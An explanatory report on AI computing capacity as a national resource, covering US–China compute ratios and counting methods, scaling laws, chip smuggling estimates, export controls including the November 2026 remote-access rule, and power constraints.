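# AI compute as a national resource: how gaps in computing capacity affect scientific and military power

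## The question, and what AI compute is

AI compute is the processing capacity available to train and run artificial intelligence models. Analysts measure it by the number and speed of specialised chips. At the end of 2026 the United States has roughly eight to eleven times as much as China, depending on how it is counted, and most other countries have very little. Governments restrict the export of AI chips, subsidise their manufacture and bargain over access to them because they assume that such gaps affect national power.

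How much gaps in AI compute matter is an open question. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asks whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI computing resources can make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. It also asks whether a nation could invest too much in the wrong path and end up weaker than rivals that spent more wisely on AI or, in the extreme case, on different technologies altogether. It answers neither question. The researchers interviewed senior national security figures, and none expressed confidence in predicting the outcome. OpenAI has an interest in governments believing that compute matters, yet its researchers are reluctant to say how much. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, calls the unusually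 wide uncertainty a strategic risk in its own right.

Much depends on what "decisively" means. To illustrate what it could mean, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of ordinary progress. The United States' planned Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a nuclear deterrent depends on being hard to find, would then face sensors some fifty years beyond anything expected at the end of their service life. This would happen before the last of the twelve had first deployed. But the thought experiment assumes ten times the speed of discovery, not ten times the compute, and most of the difficulty lies in getting from more compute to faster discovery.

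### Chips, data centres and the three uses of compute

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of what running an AI model involves. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia. Analysts often add up chips of different makes by converting them to "H100-equivalents", where one H100-equivalent is any hardware with the processing speed of one Nvidia H100 GPU. A data centre is a building that houses thousands of AI chips, along with the networking, power supply and cooling that let them work on one problem.

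*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. OpenAI's were in data centres with a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. That is a little over a kilowatt, about what a toaster uses, for each H100-equivalent.

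Developers put this capacity to three uses. The first, training compute, builds a model such as the one behind a phone chatbot. The developer feeds the model trillions of words, has it predict each next fragment of text, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the errors. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and software rewards good answers.

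Experimental compute is the computing used to test ideas before the final training run. For example, a team that suspects near-duplicate web pages in the training text harm the model might train one small model with them and one without, then compare the two. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes ideas and compute as dependent on each other, because a team needs spare chips to learn whether its ideas are good and needs ideas to test before spare chips are useful.

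Inference compute runs the finished model on actual work. Redrafting a letter with a chatbot uses chips in a data centre for a few seconds, while a model that spends the night repairing a company's software needs far more compute. Since the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer, extra inference compute has also improved answers to hard problems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks and finds that the longer a task takes a human, the more text a model generally has to generate before it succeeds. A country short of inference compute would therefore run fewer copies of a model, and might also get worse results from each copy.

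Final training runs can be a small part of an AI company's total compute, though they attract most of the attention. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the AI company disclosed $8.9 billion of spending on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, which covers both experiments and training, and less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic has also stated that most of the models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, though its largest models may well have needed more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, singles out the 10^26 figure as bad news for anyone hoping to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a million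 of them would finish a run of that size in about three days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had probably more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary in favour of export controls, compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer units and tries out fewer new products. On this view, a compute gap affects a country's best model less than it affects how many experiments its researchers can run and how many copies of the model it can deploy.

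### What a tenfold increase buys

Developers pay for large training runs partly because they can predict the result. The quantity they predict is loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses text that it has not seen before; lower is better. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the basic form:

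$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is the compute and L(C) is the resulting loss. L∞ is a floor that the loss stays above however much compute is used, because text is never perfectly predictable. A is a constant that sets the scale, and the exponent α determines how fast the loss approaches the floor. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−α), whatever the starting value of C.

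*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the study that made these curves famous, found a small exponent, about 0.054, using a version of the formula without the floor. Since 10^(−0.054) is about 0.88, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 12%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 12%. Halving the loss by increasing compute alone would take roughly 375,000 times the original amount. People who doubt the value of a large compute lead have these diminishing returns in mind.

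The exponent of 0.054 comes from a local fit to data, and different training set-ups give different exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that a fit without the floor can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. Even with double the exponent, ten times the compute removes about 22% of the loss instead of 12%, and the 22% applies only to the part above the floor.

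No agreed formula converts loss into ability. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but that it leaves out reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training stages and from reasoning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times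 faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A scaling law predicts loss fairly reliably for a fixed method. It is much less certain whether a given fall in loss will bring a gentle improvement or an abrupt new ability, and the incentives of rival states depend on which occurs.

Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, because model designs and training data improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this gain in algorithmic efficiency through "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new technique halves the compute that a task requires, a thousand chips can do the work that previously took two thousand. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1-fold to about 300-fold. The article gives a best guess of tenfold, and an 80% chance that the true gain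 is between twofold and fiftyfold, with the caveat that the guess might change from day to day.

These rates can be used to convert a compute gap into a delay. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute could build today's leading model in a year. At twofold a year the wait is a little over three years, and at fiftyfold about seven months. This assumes that the weaker party gets the new methods. The gap remains even then, because the leader uses the same methods on more chips. Some methods also bring larger gains at larger scales. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older kind of network by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that scale. Both runs were tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold at the frontier, but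 if it does, better methods help the country with more compute most.

### Why governments treat compute as a national resource

Compute is scarce, and while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use it. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI attributes the shortage mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centre capacity belonging to xAI, a direct competitor. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

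Compute is also physical. Data centres need land and electricity, and a shortage of power can hold back a country that has plenty of money. The chips depend on a handful of firms. Nvidia designs many of the most advanced, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and very few companies supply the high-speed memory they need. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from a Washington think tank that advocates American leadership in AI, argues that this narrow supply chain makes compute much easier for a government to control than algorithms or know-how. Officials can also count compute in chips or megawatts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the way the company divides its compute as one of three indicators for the public to watch.

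Much of this capacity belongs to private companies, so calling it "national" assumes that the government can use it when needed. Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures. National Inference Compute is the rate of useful model output, at a given quality, that a country can sustain. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing capacity for a national purpose and when that capacity is running. A country with more chips but a long delay could be worse placed in a crisis than a rival that has fewer chips but can use them sooner.

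AI compute differs from oil, a natural comparison, in two ways. First, chips lose value even if nobody uses them, so they can't be saved for later like oil in the ground. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, by Epoch AI's figures, so after three years the same money buys more than twice the processing. A government therefore cannot stockpile chips for the next decade, and a country that wants to keep a lead has to keep buying new ones. Second, oil has to be transported to its user, but a customer can rent compute in another country over a network, which is called remote access. The United Arab Emirates and the United States have announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Which country can count that compute as its own will depend on who rents it and on what terms.

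Unlike a chip, a training method can be used by any number of laboratories at once, and methods spread quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and R1 performed about as well. CNAS reports a wide belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) or through informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Training a model ties up scarce hardware, but the result is a file that its owner can publish or a thief can copy. Rivals can therefore gain the advantage that a country buys with training compute, but they still need enough hardware to run millions of copies of the model.

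### From chips to power

A compute lead affects the balance between states only if compute yields better models, those models yield discoveries, and those discoveries yield military strength that rivals take into account. The advantage can shrink or grow at each step. Diminishing returns and copying narrow the gap between models, while a larger budget for experiments can widen it. Confirming a discovery may still require slow laboratory work, but discovering a better way to build AI could make the lead self-reinforcing. The time from discovery to military use also varies: a new material can take many years to reach a weapon in service, while a new way into an enemy's computer network may be usable the same day.

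At the last link, a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal may lose little by being behind, or may fear the future enough to act before the lead takes full effect. The whole chain also assumes that the compute went into a kind of AI that turns out to matter, and the converse question puts that assumption in doubt.

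## How much compute each country has, and how it is counted

The United States has far more AI compute than China on every current estimate, but the estimated ratio ranges from about 6:1 to about 14:1. Much of that spread arises because analysts can count the chips located in a country, the chips its companies own anywhere in the world, or the capacity its companies can use, including what they rent abroad. For example, a chip in a Malaysian data centre that an American cloud company owns and a Chinese customer uses to run a model could count towards a different country under each method.

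### Location, ownership and use

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the latest count by location, from October 2026. Of all the AI compute added since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1, with 18% left for all other countries combined. The technology writer Dan Wang also uses the figure "roughly seven times" in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November by the Hoover Institution.

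The gap between the United States and China is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026) projects a wider gap of 11 to 1 by location for the end of 2026. The report was written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the lead to grow. The later date explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales in the second half of 2026 would add a little under 60% to everything sold before. Even if the United States received 80% of those chips,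 China's share would have to be little more than 1% for the ratio to reach 11 to 1. That seems too low, so the two estimates probably also start from different figures for how much compute China already has.

Pilz and Khan project a ratio of 8.1 to 1 between the United States and China when compute is counted by who uses it rather than where it is located. If the American total is about the same on both counts, Chinese firms can use roughly a third more compute than there is in China, because they rent the extra abroad. A new American rule is meant to stop this renting, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). If it works, the ratio by use will move towards the ratio by location.

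Counting compute by owner gives the most lopsided result. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese firms held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Smuggling may explain much of the difference between China's 5% by ownership and its 10% by location, since company disclosures are unlikely to include smuggled chips. China's 5% amounts to about one million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Adding the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled through 2025, its median figure, would bring China's share to about 8%.

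Pilz and Khan also compare the five largest AI developers on each side, because those companies build the leading models. They project a ratio of 10 to 1, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 6 and 18. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses 9 to 1. Parrack argues that the United States can safely slow its AI development, and a large compute lead supports that argument.

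| Basis of the count | US to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute added in each country since 2022 | about 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Chips in each country, end of 2026 | 11 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |
| Chips owned by five US companies and by all Chinese firms, end of 2025 | at least 13 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity each country's firms can use, end of 2026 | 8.1 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |
| Five largest developers on each side, end of 2026 | 10 to 1 | Pilz and Khan |

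### How analysts make the estimates

Most estimates start with chip sales. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter, and Epoch AI combines that revenue with estimated prices to estimate how many chips it sold. For example, if Nvidia took in $30 billion in a quarter and the average chip cost $30,000, it would have sold about a million chips. If the price estimate is wrong, the count will be wrong too. Epoch AI checks its results against Nvidia's statement that it shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. For the whole industry, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* also draws on company disclosures, analysts and the press.

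Epoch AI uses customs records to track where chips went, because sales figures do not show this. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, which gives the records a common starting point. But the chips are hard to trace once servers pass through other countries. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

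Smuggling adds a lot of uncertainty to China's total. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Using the low and high estimates instead gives a total between 1.6 million and 2.9 million. The United States had about 15 million at the time, so uncertainty about smuggling alone could put the ratio of US to Chinese compute between 5 to 1 and 9 to 1.

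Analysts also count data centres one by one, using satellite images, permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is visible from above, and its size indicates how much electricity a site can use and so roughly how many chips it can hold. Analysts cannot tell from an image which chips are inside, and they can miss smaller sites. Epoch AI's list of large computing clusters covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, a caveat that Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, considers more important than the headline numbers. In a 2025 count from the list, reproduced by Human Progress, the United States had 75% of the listed capacity and China 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), America's central bank, also uses Epoch AI's cluster data and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

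Company filings are better evidence of who bought chips than of who uses them. Epoch AI cautions that its ownership data do not track use, since most leading AI developers run their models on other companies' hardware. In September 2026 it began publishing separate estimates of use, but these cover only five developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

### How the unit changes the result

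H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but the speed of reading from memory can also limit an AI system. To produce each token (a word or fragment of a word), a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, a rate known as its memory bandwidth. If the parameters take up 50 billion bytes, the chip can read them 67 times a second, so a single user gets at most 67 tokens a second. The chip's arithmetic speed alone would allow about 20,000. Operators make up much of the difference by producing tokens for many users each time the chip reads the parameters, but memory bandwidth often remains the limit.

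Pilz and Khan's 10 to 1 ratio between the five largest American developers and the five largest Chinese ones falls to about 6.2 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth. Chips in China tend to be weaker in arithmetic than in memory. The clearest example is the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but almost 20% more memory bandwidth. A thousand H20s therefore count as about 150 H100s for arithmetic and nearly 1,200 for reading from memory. A country with many such chips is better equipped to run models than to train them.

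Inference depends on the links between chips as well as on bandwidth, because large models run on many chips that have to exchange data quickly. Epoch AI has built an index of inference performance that includes memory and these links. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newest systems seem to be better at inference than expected from their arithmetic speed. If so, a count by arithmetic may understate the lead of a country that buys most of them.

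A chip's rated speed can also differ from its speed in practice. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, but Epoch AI bases that comparison on the makers' specifications and warns that it may not reflect real performance. If Huawei's chips are slower than rated, China is further behind than the usual ratios suggest.

Some analysts measure compute in B300-equivalents, based on Nvidia's newer B300 chip. The choice of chip changes every total but not the ratio between two countries, as long as the analyst compares all chips on the same kind of arithmetic.

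### Checking a national total

Reports in April 2026 gave China's official total as 1,882 exaflops. One exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, but the number means little until one knows which operations. AI chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits or, more crudely and about twice as fast, in 8 bits. Makers also advertise speeds that assume the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, whereas "dense" speeds include every operation. An H100 performs about 0.989 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations a second. If the official total uses the same measure, then

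$$\frac{1{,}882 \times 10^{18}}{0.989 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.9 \text{ million H100-equivalents}$$

China's official total equals about 1.9 million H100-equivalents if it counts 16-bit operations, or about 950,000 if it counts 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies roughly 2 million for the end of 2025, and a 10% share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then would also be 2 million. These figures favour the 16-bit reading but are far from proving it, partly because the official total may leave out smuggled chips, in which case China would have more than 1.9 million.

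A ranking that puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with 23 million H100-equivalents, must include unfinished sites. Chip makers had sold only about 20 million to the entire world by the end of 2025, and the Emirates could not have caught up since, because all countries other than the United States and China share 18% of the total. The mistake is easy to make because Epoch AI's cluster data list planned sites, some without a completion date, alongside working ones. The five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would hold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents if it were as power-efficient as OpenAI's data centres were in 2025. It would need chips about five times as efficient to reach 23 million.

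Forecasters can usefully count announced sites if they say they are doing so. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, assuming developers complete most of what they have announced. The 2026 figure is close to the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI alone was using a year earlier.

### From a national total to usable power

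No government or company can direct all of a country's chips at one problem. The five American companies with 71% of the world's compute use some of it for their own products and rent out much of the rest. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are available to rent. OpenAI was then using about 1.7 million, roughly a ninth of what the United States had. Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI compute is still outside the top laboratories, although the laboratories' share could become much larger within a few years.

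Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. A single Chinese project with all of the country's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. To do this, China would have had to take chips away from every other company and use, and make Huawei and Nvidia hardware in scattered data centres work together. Still, a 7 to 1 lead in national compute does not guarantee the same lead for a country's largest project.

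China has no AI data centre close in size to the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. That makes Colossus 2 about 14 times as large, whereas the total compute located in the United States is about seven times that located in China. Site size matters more for training, which requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, than for inference, because separate copies of a model can run in separate places.

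The two measures that Pruet and colleagues propose come closer to usable power than a count of chips. They give no formula for National Inference Compute, the rate of useful output that a country can sustain at a given quality, but one can write it as

$$\text{NIC}(q) = \sum_i N_i \, s_i \, r_i(q)$$

where N_i is the number of chips of type i, s_i is the share of them that run finished models, and r_i(q) is the number of tokens a second that one such chip produces with a model of quality q.

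Two imaginary countries, A and B, use the same type of chip. A has a million chips and uses half of them for inference, while B has 100,000 and uses 80%. If both have a model of the required quality that produces 100 tokens a second per chip, A can produce 50 million tokens a second and B 8 million. A has ten times as many chips as B but only about six times the output. If B's model needs twice as much computation for the same quality, B's output falls to 4 million tokens a second and A's lead grows to more than twelve to one. If none of B's models reaches the required quality, B's National Inference Compute at that level is zero, however many chips it has.

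Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States had more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI in early 2026. By their estimate, these GPUs could run the most sophisticated reasoning models of the time to produce, in a single day, several times as much text as all the books ever written. They add that nobody has yet found a way for output on that scale to change the foundations of national power. To compare countries by their output, analysts would also need to agree on a test of quality, and a test of programming might rank two countries differently from a test of intelligence analysis.

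Pruet and colleagues propose Compute Mobilization Latency, the delay before a government can put computing capacity to national use. They reason that a large but decentralised stock of chips might be of little help in a crisis against an adversary that has integrated its computing with its military and intelligence services.

How much a delay matters depends on how long the crisis lasts. Suppose that country A can mobilise ten times as much compute as country B but needs 60 days to do so, while B needs 10. For 50 days only B has any mobilised capacity, but by day 66 A has done more computing in total. The delay could decide a month-long crisis but would make little difference in a year-long war.

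## What widens or narrows the gap between countries

A country's AI compute is a stock that grows as new chips arrive. If the United States has U and China has C, and they add u and c during a year, the ratio at the end of the year is

$$\frac{U+u}{C+c}$$

The compute gap between two countries, measured as a ratio, widens when the leading country's stock grows by a larger percentage than the other's. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 15 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* projects that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million in 2026. If the United States gets 78% of those, which was its share of all new compute in the first half of the year, it will add about 18 million, and China will have to add 2.4 million to keep the ratio from growing. A change in policy can move the ratio quickly because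 one year of Nvidia's shipments now exceeds everything the industry had sold before.

China can make chips, buy them legally or smuggle them in, and its companies can also rent chips abroad.

### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, a little over a third of the 2.4 million and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. At the favourable end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output would be 6% of Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a lower estimate, from the Institute for Progress, of 1 to 2% of American production. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also design AI chips, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of the scarce memory from China's main supplier this year.

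Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main reason is that export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which project a circuit's pattern onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's chips, has to form fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and riskier. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can compensate with larger chips, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the share of working chips on comparable processes at 90% for TSMC and below 50% for SMIC.

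For now, memory limits Huawei's output even more. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. By then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to mass-produce HBM. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year, about 240,000 will have Chinese HBM, and half will have a slower kind of memory.

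Epoch AI also calculates what would happen if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much processing speed per gigabyte, giving it about 200 times the output. In 2028, it would have 11 times as much memory and 9 times the speed per gigabyte, or about 100 times the output. China's memory shortage would ease, but its chips would fall further behind in speed per gigabyte, which would cancel much of the gain.

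The analyst firm Futurum is more optimistic about China than Epoch AI is. Its *Escape Velocity* places CXMT one product cycle behind the leading memory makers, while Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. Even if Futurum is right, CXMT would still need the factories to make advanced memory in quantity. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China makes 18 times as much HBM by the end of 2030. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

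### Legal purchases

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. According to the Institute for Progress, both exceed the processing limit in the export rules almost tenfold. The best Nvidia chip China could previously buy was the much slower H20.

McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The sales would also exceed the 2.4 million H100-equivalents China needs to keep the gap from growing. McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and opposes the sales, but the arithmetic does not depend on that. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, also expect H200s to relieve China's shortage of training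 compute in the short term.

Sales on that scale do not seem to have happened. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, which would have been very unlikely if three million H200s had arrived. One legal obstacle is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, requires applicants to certify that their exports will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers. IFP points out that BIS has given no method for checking this.

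China's own government also limits the country's access to foreign chips. When the US lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. McGuire calls this a negotiating tactic to get better chips, but it could equally be a way to guarantee customers for Huawei.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives two estimates of smuggling through 2025. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Supermicro. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI adjusts the total for false allegations and undetected cases, and gets a median estimate of 530,000.

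The other method multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one sells, and gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two methods produces the median of 660,000 and the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI guesses about a quarter, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

Smuggling may have grown in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds signs in public trade statistics that at least $11 billion of AI servers reached China through other countries this year. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier smuggling. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers were for AI because shipments from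 Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip supply chain.

Enforcement of US export controls on AI chips has been slow. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists resale through third countries among the gaps in the controls. According to press reports summarised in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, after the affair became public.

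### Renting abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish the figure. The upper bound includes all the capacity that might be for rent, so the actual amount is probably much closer to the lower bound. According to Pilz and Khan's projections, rented compute is about a quarter of the compute available to Chinese firms.

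On November 15, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop companies from renting computing power to get round limits on chip exports. The rule, which took effect four days later, restricts the supply of chips to data centres rather than renting itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

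"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as much at the end of 2025. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot simply split a large customer's work among linked buildings.

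The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese firm, it needs a licence for that change of use. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is weaker for a company that can manage with the chips it has than for one that needs new Nvidia chips every year. Morrison Foerster, a law firm with clients in the industry, considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements contestable.

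To make diversion harder, the rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers without American approval to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

The rule leaves several gaps. A Chinese firm could apparently rent just under the threshold at many unconnected data centres. This would be of little use for a large training run but adequate for running models. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an app shows its users. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Because the rule depends on who the customer is, a Brazilian or Indian company can run a Chinese open-weight model on as many American chips as it likes. Bresnick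 (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure abroad helps Chinese models spread in this way.

BIS can also grant licences, so the rule's effect depends on how the administration uses that power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without abolishing it. Companies reacted at once. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

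### Electricity, permits and money

The United States can get the chips but has to find the power to run them. Nvidia's B300 draws 1.2 kilowatts. If 78% of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will ship in 2026 draw that much, they will need about 5.5 gigawatts before cooling, nearly three times what OpenAI's data centres used at the end of 2025. New power lines and plants take years to build, and communities can refuse permits. Rhodium Group describes a growing backlash against data centres before the November 2026 midterm elections. The federal government has tried to shorten the delays, and ARI's *The Weakest Link* describes plans to prepare federal and military sites with environmental approvals in place and to put power for AI on an emergency fast track.

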